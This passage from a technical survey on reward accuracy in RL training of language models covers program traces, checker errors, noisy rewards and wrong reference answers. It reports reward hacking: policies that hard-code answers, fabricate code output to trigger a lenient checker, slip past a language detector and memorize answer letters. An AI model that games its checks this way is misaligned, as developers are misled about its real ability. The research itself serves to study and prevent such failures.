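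When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics this way, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without the interpreter. The model kept calling the interpreter about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. Correcting the credit for code and making other changes to support its use raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.61 points.

Rewarding tool use directly can also fail. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that answered questions about images often skipped the available tools when only accuracy earned a reward. An extra reward for using tools made them call tools more often, but they frequently gave their answer before calling the tool. The structure reward in the Prolog study has a similar weakness, because a program can contain facts and constraints that don't affect its answer.

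Hiding a problem's values is a more reliable way to prevent hard-coding. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and other values in two kinds of scheduling problem with placeholders and gave the real values only to the running program. Without those values, the models wrote 97% less text trying to solve the problems in prose. Warning the models in the prompt had cut such text by less than a third on these problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The main drawback was that one of the two models produced about 50% more reasoning per problem.

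For the babysitting problem, this would mean asking for a function of `rate` and `minutes` without giving their values, 12 and 50. The model couldn't work out the answer and write `return 10`, because it wouldn't have the numbers. It could still write the spurious `60 - minutes`, so hiding the values works best when the function is also checked on several sets of values. The method also requires problems whose numbers can be separated from the wording, and Amonkar and colleagues tested it only on prompted models. Training would push a model much harder toward other ways around the calculation.

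## Rewards that check more than the final answer, and the errors execution adds

A program that does its own calculation produces intermediate values, and a reward can depend on those as well as the final answer. In the babysitting problem, the function divides 50 by 60 to get about 0.83 hours, then multiplies by 12. If it prints `hours` before returning, a checker can compare both `hours` and the final answer with a reference solution. The spurious program `60 - minutes` would match only the final answer and lose part of the reward.

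However, valid solutions can compute different intermediate values. The program `rate * minutes / 60` computes 600, then 10, and never produces 0.83. A checker that only compares numbers would treat it like the spurious program.

### Checkpoints from a running program

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used values printed by programs to reward solutions written in prose. They started with 10,008 competitive-programming problems, each with a solution that the contest site had accepted. A language model rewrote the problems as everyday stories, so that the policy would have to reason instead of recalling code. It also added print statements to each solution, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. These checkpoints printed values at points such as after a sorting step, at an important branch or when a key variable changes. The instructions suggested 5 to 15 per program.

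In one example, the task is to join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the string that comes first alphabetically. The program prints the fragments as given, the sorted list, the joined string fqkqzbz and the answer. These values are reliable because they come from running an accepted program.

During training, the policy solves the story problem in prose and marks where each step begins. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads this solution next to the printed values and decides how many of the reference steps it completes correctly. The Code-Instrumented Reward is the completed fraction:

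$$r = \frac{k}{K}$$

Here K is the number of reference steps and k is the number completed. A solution that completes three of four steps and then goes wrong receives 0.75, while a binary reward would give it 0.

Zhang and colleagues call this signal perfectly accurate and say it avoids the need for a fallible neural network. That is true of the printed values, but Qwen3-4B makes the comparison and can get it wrong. It might also mark down a valid solution that takes a different route from the program.

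They compared several rewards by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in three areas.

| Reward | Mathematics | General reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.7% | 60.2% | 44.6% |
| Binary, final answer only | 69.4% | 63.8% | 48.0% |
| Code-Instrumented Reward | 70.5% | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| Learned step-scorer, PRM800K | 67.4% | 61.4% | 45.2% |
| Learned step-scorer, Math-Shepherd | 65.3% | 62.1% | 46.0% |

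In mathematics, the Code-Instrumented Reward gained 3.8 points and the binary reward 2.7. Nearly three quarters of that 1.1-point difference comes from AIME, where accuracy was 30.0% with the Code-Instrumented Reward and 26.7% with the binary reward, a difference of two problems out of 60. On the other three benchmarks, the two rewards were within a point of each other.

The two learned step-scorers, which predict whether each step is correct, did worse than the binary reward. But this was a hard test for them, because both had learned only from mathematics solutions, while the training problems included string puzzles and simulations. They also had no reference values to compare the steps with.

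In principle, a right answer reached through wrong steps should earn less under this reward. But the scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether fewer of the rewarded solutions contained wrong steps.

*Correct Is Not Enough* uses the word "executor" for something quite different from an interpreter. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to write only the reasoning, and a second language model with fixed parameters then wrote the answer. Their reward is

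$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is a learned score for the quality of the reasoning, and u is the change in the second model's success rate when it sees the reasoning. Compared with rewarding V alone, this raised average mathematics accuracy from 64.72% to 69.23% for Qwen2.5-7B, with gains of 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B.

The second model can ignore or repair bad reasoning, so the answer doesn't have to follow from the written steps. If the answer is right and bad reasoning doesn't change the success rate, the policy still receives a reward of 0.5. The formula also penalizes reasoning with a higher quality score more when reasoning lowers the success rate. If u is −0.5, a quality score of 0.9 reduces the reward by 0.225, but a score of 0.1 reduces it by only 0.025.

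### A reward in five parts

A small student project at Stanford University split the reward for a program into separate checks. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to write short Python-style programs and scored them as follows:

| Check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is inside the right tags | 0.05 |
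| The program parses | 0.10 |
| It runs without an error | 0.15 |
| It uses each given number exactly once | 0.20 |
| It also reaches the target | 0.50 |

Given the numbers 83, 78, 1 and 39 and a target of 82, the model wrote (83 − 78) + 39 − 1. This uses every number once but equals 43, so it earned 0.50. In another problem, the model subtracted a 9 that wasn't among the given numbers and earned 0.30. A program hard-coded to return the target would also earn 0.30, because it would fail the check on number use. That check is therefore a simple defence against hard-coding, though few word problems require every number to appear exactly once.

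For comparison, the students trained the same model with ordinary prose reasoning and a reward that depended almost entirely on the final expression. They reported the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem with c right answers among n attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 0.45 and pass@16 is 1. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@16 here is the share of problems the model solved at least once.

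| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.338 | 0.800 |
| SFT, then prose with the ordinary reward | 0.551 | 0.780 |
| SFT, then programs with the five-part reward | 0.613 | 0.720 |

The five-part reward made single attempts more reliable, but the advantage disappeared at pass@2, where the scores were 0.663 and 0.665. Across all 16 attempts, the model solved fewer problems, probably because it had settled on a narrower set of approaches.

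These differences are small for a test with 50 problems. The change in pass@16 is three problems, and each figure comes from one training run. The prompt changed along with the reward, and the new prompt forbade free-form reasoning and asked for a program, so either change could have caused the gain.

Countdown also can't show whether undeserved rewards became rarer, because any expression that follows the rules and reaches the target is a valid solution, however the model found it. Although the prompt asked for one operation per line, the trained model put the whole calculation on a single line, such as `a = (44 + 19) + 35`. That left no intermediate results to check, and the partial rewards went mostly to the program's form, as the structure rewards did in the Prolog study.

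### Penalizing code that fails

A reward can also depend on whether code runs at all. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, trained models that can call Python several times while they reason and then write the final answer themselves. Their reward is

$$R = R_a + \omega R_c$$

R_a is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. R_c, which the paper calls a code execution reward, is −1 if every piece of code in the response fails and 0 otherwise. It is therefore a penalty, meant to keep the model from endlessly retrying broken code.

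With ω set to 0.1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. A version with different SFT data reached 41.0% with the penalty and 38.3% without it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain equals about one and a half problems, although each score averages 16 attempts per problem.

Stronger penalties, such as an ω of 0.5, made performance worse. Li and colleagues suggest that these penalties discourage the model from experimenting with code. At 0.5, a right answer loses half its reward if all the code failed, and a wrong answer scores −0.5. A model could presumably avoid that risk by writing no code.

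This penalty doesn't address undeserved rewards, because the answer needn't depend on the code. A single working line, such as `print(1)`, avoids the penalty.

### Valid reasoning that earns nothing

When the interpreter supplies the answer, a program must run to earn the full reward. A program based on good reasoning can still fail to run, for example because of a syntax error. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs with Background Operators* (2024) reports that most of the faulty Prolog solutions from Llama-3.1-8B contained syntax errors. In one problem about dice, the model set up a search for the number of dice but tried to compute a power inside the division operation.

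The choice of programming language affects how much a model loses this way. In *Arithmetic Reasoning with LLM*, Yang, Chen and Tam (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on GSM8K solutions in different formats. The model solved 55.12% of the test problems with Python, 41.5% with Prolog and 33.8% with prose. Python perhaps did better than Prolog because the model had seen much more of it in pretraining, but even with Prolog the benefits of execution outweighed its errors.

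An interpreter can also fail over small errors in syntax or wording. *π-CoT* (2025) uses Prolog to answer questions that combine several facts, a task outside mathematics. Prolog returned no solution for 20.0% to 39.6% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some programs lacked quotation marks, and others failed because two strings didn't match exactly. When the model received the retrieved facts and reasoned in prose instead, it could often resolve the mismatches.

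Some failed programs contain poor reasoning. With the declarative prompt in the Prolog study, Mellgren and colleagues found that 11% to 16% of failed attempts left a variable without a value because the program didn't include enough information about the problem to determine an answer.

A program with correct logic can still fail if it exceeds a time limit. A model might write a program that counts arrangements by generating every one, which works for a thousand arrangements but not for ten billion. A prose solution to the larger problem would need a formula, so it wouldn't run into the limit.

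A program can lose its reward because of rounding on numeric questions as well as on multiple-choice ones. A result of 3.3333 fails against a reference answer of 3.33 if the check allows a difference of only 0.001. The library Yang and colleagues used to connect Python to Prolog couldn't handle decimals at all, so they evaluated only problems with whole-number answers.

A program that returns a number can't express a proof, such as the proof that there are infinitely many primes. A final-answer reward can't score that proof in prose either, so programs are at no disadvantage there. They are at more of a disadvantage when a problem has a numeric answer but the hard part is a proof, as in finding the largest number with some property. A program can test candidates up to a limit, but showing that no larger number qualifies takes an argument. The model could write that argument in a proof language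 such as Lean, but this also requires translating the problem into that language.

### Which prose answers checkers reject

Prose solutions can also be falsely rejected, because a checker must find the answer in the text and recognize different ways of writing it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured these errors by rewriting answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period after ½. A checker that rejects the new version is certainly wrong, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. The audit used 4,990 answers and four checkers to produce 307,420 verdicts.

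Checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, had the lowest and third-highest acceptance rates, and they gave different verdicts on about half of the answers.

The next table gives the highest rejection rate for each kind of rewriting, counting only forms the checker is supposed to handle. Xin didn't test programs, so the last column is an inference about a program that returns a number.

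| What differs in the answer | Highest rate of wrong rejections | Would returning a number avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks or punctuation | 50.0% | Yes |
| Marks that set off a formula | 48.8% | Yes |
| Notation for sets | 37.5% | No, the answer isn't a single number |
| Notation for roots | 35.1% | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Fraction or decimal | 25.4% | Yes, apart from rounding |
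| Style of brackets | 18.7% | Not if the answer is an expression |

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. A program that returns a number would avoid all of these, but so would a few lines of code that clean up the text before the comparison. These failures are therefore a weak reason to switch to programs.

Returning a number also removes the need to find the answer in a sentence. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of an answer, three of the checkers accepted between 28.2% and 48.9% of the resulting sentences. Acceptance ranged from 0% to 75.1% for answers in a LaTeX box, the usual way to mark a final answer. The audit doesn't count these rejections as errors, because some checkers are designed to run after another program has extracted the answer.

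Other ambiguities remain in both formats. A program could return 25 or 0.25 for a percentage, or give minutes when the reference is in hours.

One of the checkers, which uses the algebra library SymPy, accepted 87.3% of equivalent answers and crashed on the rest. It rejected none. Separating crashes from wrong answers is also useful for program traces. Both usually receive a reward of zero, but a crash alone doesn't show that the reasoning was wrong. Developers who count the two separately can see how many of those zeros come from failed execution.

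The same checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so off-by-one answers can pass when the correct value is 10,000 or more. Program-based answers are exposed to this mistake as well, because programs often return long decimals and checking them requires some tolerance. A small absolute tolerance avoids the mistake.

These rates don't predict how many rewards a real training run would lose. The audit applied its rewritings systematically, but a policy tends to write answers in one or two forms and can learn which ones earn a reward. For the short whole-number answers in GSM8K, a sensible extraction rule probably removes most of the difference between prose and programs.

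### Finding wrong reference answers

Even a perfect checker gives bad rewards if the reference answer is wrong, because a valid solution won't match it and earns nothing. Running programs can help find wrong reference answers.

Mellgren and colleagues ran an existing Prolog solution for each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems and compared the results with the dataset's answers. The two differed on 15 problems. The GSM8K answer was wrong in 14 of these, about 0.19% of all the problems, and the program was wrong in one. The researchers corrected all 15 before training.

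The true rate is probably higher, because the programs weren't an independent test. Yang and colleagues generated them with GPT-4, then corrected faulty ones by hand until all the results counted as accurate. If "accurate" meant agreeing with GSM8K, they could have changed a correct program to fit a wrong answer. An earlier Prolog version of the dataset had the same weakness. *Exploring an LM to generate Prolog Predicates from Mathematics Questions* (2023) describes showing ChatGPT the GSM8K solutions and regenerating any program that didn't give the expected result.

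*KisMATH* (2025) reports a more independent check, which compared the reference answers to 1,000 GSM8K test problems with answers from OpenAI's o3 and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions. The 1.1% rate of wrong answers is about six times the rate in the Prolog check, although the two checks covered different parts of the dataset.

Programs would work better for this purpose if the model wrote them without seeing the reference answer. Reinforcement learning already produces many such programs for each problem. If most of them return the same number, and that number differs from the reference answer, a person should check the problem before training continues on it.

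## How much inaccurate rewards harm training

Program traces have drawbacks, so using them to get more accurate rewards is worthwhile only if inaccurate rewards do real harm. The harm from undeserved rewards depends largely on whether the policy can learn to get more of them.

### Errors that strike at random

Suppose that rewards go wrong at random, so that once we know whether a trace is valid, nothing else about it affects the chance of an error. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the probability that an invalid trace earns the reward. Let b be the false-rejection rate, the probability that a valid trace doesn't. Write r for the reward that a trace deserves (1 if valid, 0 if not) and r̃ for the reward it gets. A valid trace gets 1 − b on average and an invalid one gets a, and one line covers both cases:

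$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

Training compares traces, so the constant a drops out and leaves the deserved reward multiplied by 1 − a − b. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal towards valid reasoning without changing its direction. The lucky-answer rate g is a false-acceptance rate, like a. It is 0.2 for blind guessing among five options, and the rough estimate from the ReFT scores was 0.3. With no false rejections, 70% to 80% of the signal would remain.

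GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the update keeps a fraction (1 − a − b)σ/σ̃ of its size, where σ is the standard deviation of the deserved rewards and σ̃ that of the actual ones. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, the fraction is exactly 1 − a − b. If there are no false rejections and a share p of the traces is valid, GRPO's fraction works out to

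$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-a)\,p}{a+(1-a)\,p}}$$

| Push that remains | a = 0.02 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 (hard problem) | 91% | 53% | 43% |
| p = 0.4 | 98% | 78% | 69% |
| p = 0.8 (easy problem) | 99% | 87% | 81% |

Lucky answers reduce the push most on hard problems, because they add rewarded traces to the group and make the rare valid one stand out less. False rejections reduce it more on easy problems. When b is 0.2, 88% of the push remains on the hard problem and 67% on the easy one.

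Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as 1 − a − b is above zero. At zero the rewards carry no information, and below zero training makes the policy worse. They estimate that halving the signal roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When they flipped verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, accuracy rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative.

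Real runs often stop before the slower policy has caught up. Gupta and Joshi report that clean rewards gave a score of 20.8% in that experiment. With a signal of 0.3, the score was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. These problems were hard for the model, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why false acceptances lowered the score more.

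A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. It keeps its full strength while errors weaken the reward, so the policy settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this and find that the loss varies widely between models. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points on the MATH benchmark and Qwen3-4B lost 12.8. In their GRPO run with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which is closer to the case of lucky guessing, Qwen3-0.6B fell only from 78.38% to 75.73% on GSM8K. Their training left out clipping, which may explain some of the larger losses. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points in a short test.

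### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to trigger reward errors that depend on what it writes, but not errors that occur at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for up to 500 steps, adding one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

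Random errors mostly just delayed learning. False rejections did too, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. In that case, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words.

False acceptances did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up the output, rather than simply inserting the word into a normal solution.

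The error rate before training predicted the result poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range and lowered the initial error rate. The results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards now trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

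When a phrase triggered false acceptances, the two most important factors were how often the model already used the phrase and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average, as judged by a correct checker.

| Responses with the phrase are | Phrase common at the start | Phrase rare at the start |
|---|---|---|
| better than average | learning stalls | phrase spreads and learning stalls |
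| worse than average | accuracy collapses | phrase fades, with little effect |

Using a correct checker on one step in ten mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work.

### Mistakes that many problems share

Whether a wrong answer spreads also depends on how many problems the checker accepts it for. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted the right product and one wrong number for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number while keeping the false-acceptance rate fixed.

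All the problems train the same parameters, so an update on one affects the others. Marking the wrong number correct on one problem makes the model more likely to write it on every problem, and marking it incorrect does the opposite. Roughly, the wrong number becomes more likely overall when the share of problems where it is marked correct exceeds the policy's overall pass rate, with more weight on problems where the model writes it often.

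Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong number earned a reward on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong number earned a reward on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0% on average, and accuracy reached only 84.0%. The ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong number across problems.

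Li and colleagues report that two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors could differ by up to 38 points in the resulting accuracy, so it matters which errors are fixed first.

### Weak tests for programs

The mistakes in these experiments were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested naturally occurring ones, with the main comparisons and thresholds fixed in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, or about 105 each in an extended version. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks using either the original or the extended tests, in five runs of 400 steps each. Using more tests per task is much like checking a mathematics program on several sets of numbers instead of one.

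The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, however, the policy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set. Two other small models also stayed within the margin.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The policy apparently kept making its old mistakes and didn't learn to exploit the tests.

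Stricter checking made a much bigger difference for Goldman and colleagues' parser, whose questions had only two possible answers. Guessing the right one of two answers is much easier than passing even three tests of a Python function by luck, so checking a program on several inputs should help most where lucky answers are common.

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did find that natural errors harmed a model trained on competitive programming. After they added problems with weak tests, accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore special cases or write brute-force solutions that were too slow. When they instead added problems whose tests might reject correct programs, accuracy levelled off early. But they show only training curves, without error rates, and the added problems changed the training set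 as well as the rewards. Zhang's comparison isolates the effect of the tests better, though it covers only small models and short runs.

A policy can also learn from failures alone. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* for checkers that reject reliably but sometimes accept wrong solutions. Of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests, 20.7% were wrong on one benchmark and 64.5% on another. GRPO still raised the model's average pass@16 on five benchmarks from 46.85% to 48.93%, but training only to make rejected solutions less likely raised it to 52.86%. Part of that advantage may come from keeping the model's solutions varied, which helps on pass@16.

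Similarly, a wrong final answer is stronger evidence of a mistake than a right one is of valid reasoning. The method may suit prose better than programs, since a program can also fail by crashing.

### Wrong reference answers

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted the reference answers instead of the checker. For a chosen share of 2,048 training problems, they replaced the reference answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those of clean training with up to 30% of the answers corrupted. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at up to 70%. Llama models deteriorated at 50% in those two subjects, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

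These errors are systematic, since on a corrupted problem every right answer fails and one particular wrong answer always passes. Training on that problem therefore pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The model still learns, probably because the wrong answers have little in common, while the methods behind right answers carry over from problem to problem.

Llama earned nearly the same training reward in mathematics however many references were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. Even when its answers were right, its reasoning often didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama base model on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on full reasoning traces. This model improved even with 70% of the references wrong. Fine-tuning the same model on final solutions without the reasoning helped much less.

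Other experiments also show large differences between models. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. In another experiment, replacing 10% of the references with a model's own mistakes lowered the score by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Qwen models' tolerance of inaccurate rewards is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, since random rewards also raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math.

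### Whether a policy can learn to guess

The correct letter for a given five-option question never changes, so the reward errors from guessing are not purely random. If the answer is C, every invalid trace that ends in C earns the reward, and a policy that sees the question repeatedly can learn to answer C regardless of its reasoning. On that question, g then rises from 0.2 towards 1. The ReFT runs went through the same training problems for up to 300 epochs, which gave the policy many chances to memorize letters.

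Memorizing answer letters doesn't help on new questions. Since C is wrong on roughly four questions out of five, training on the other questions should also discourage a general preference for it, as in the multiplication experiment. Habits that work across many questions, such as choosing the option closest to a wrong result or ruling out implausible options, are more dangerous because they can raise both the reward and the test score while the reasoning stays bad.

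How often a habit earns reward also matters. Gupta and Joshi mention that when one of Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Blind guessing earns reward even less often, so it probably wouldn't become a serious problem on questions the policy can often solve properly unless the policy improved its guesses by memorizing answer letters or eliminating options.

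The same reasoning suggests that developers should block hard-coded answers and nearest-option matching before rare numerical coincidences. A spurious formula such as `60 - minutes` fails on most similar problems. However, a program that hard-codes its answer works on any problem the model can solve in prose, so training on other problems does not penalize it. Code that picks the nearest option also works on many questions.

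### Galactica's missing gain on MathQA

Random errors can explain part of Galactica's result but probably not all of it. With natural-language reasoning, the model gained 5.15 points on MathQA without answer options and 0.06 with them. Some of this difference would appear even if the options did no harm to training, because the model can guess correctly on problems it can't solve. If it really solves a share p of the problems and guesses correctly on a fixed share g of the rest, its test score with options is g + (1 − g)p. With g at 0.3, a 5.15-point improvement in real problem-solving would raise that score by only 3.6 points.

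Weaker rewards during training would reduce the gain again. If learning falls in proportion to the signal, which is also 70% of its full strength, the expected gain is

$$5.15 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The shortfall is therefore about 2.5 points. Each test score has a standard error of about 1.2, so the gain has a standard error of up to 1.7, and the shortfall is roughly 1.5 times that. Shrinkage and bad luck together could explain Galactica's result. Assuming a proportional reduction is fairly pessimistic, because a long run gives a slower learner time to catch up.

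The KL penalty doesn't change this much. In theory, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a valid trace over an invalid one by

$$e^{(1-a-b)/\beta}$$

Luong and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for prose, which makes this factor about 485 million for perfect rewards and 1.2 million when a is 0.3. Either value would make nearly every trace valid on any problem the policy can sometimes solve, so other limits must have stopped these models from improving long before the penalty would have.

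CodeLLAMA doesn't fit the shrinkage account well either. It gained 4.92 points without options, so by the same calculation it should have gained 2.4 points with them, but it gained 4.12. An error that the policy can learn to exploit might explain why the two models differed so much, since runs of the multiplication experiment that differed only in their random seed also had very different results. But one score per setting isn't enough to show whether the difference came from a learned shortcut or from chance.

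### Right answers with bad reasoning

Most of these studies corrupt verdicts on answers, not on reasoning. When a checker accepts a wrong answer, training teaches the policy that answer, which lowers accuracy. Rewarding flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer lowers accuracy only when the same reasoning fails on another problem. A false-acceptance rate of 0.2 or 0.3 for reasoning could therefore lower accuracy less than these experiments suggest, while still leaving many traces with bad reasoning.

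The training record can't show how many accepted responses are incorrect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for checkers that accept every correct response. The rewards depend only on what the checker accepts, so the record looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are not. The proof also applies to reasoning if "correct" means that the trace is valid, so a rising reward curve could reflect better reasoning or better guessing.

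They also work out when bad responses make up a growing share of the accepted ones. One cause is that rewarding bad responses makes them more likely, and this effect grows as they become common. Another is that an update favoring good responses over rejected ones may favor accepted bad responses even more. For example, a policy might learn to always end with an option letter. Valid solutions need a letter to earn the reward, but guesses may benefit more from the habit.

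To counter this, Moya and colleagues correct the training with correctness labels from audits of some accepted responses. In their experiments, the correction made accepted errors rarer and correct responses more common, including for a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell.
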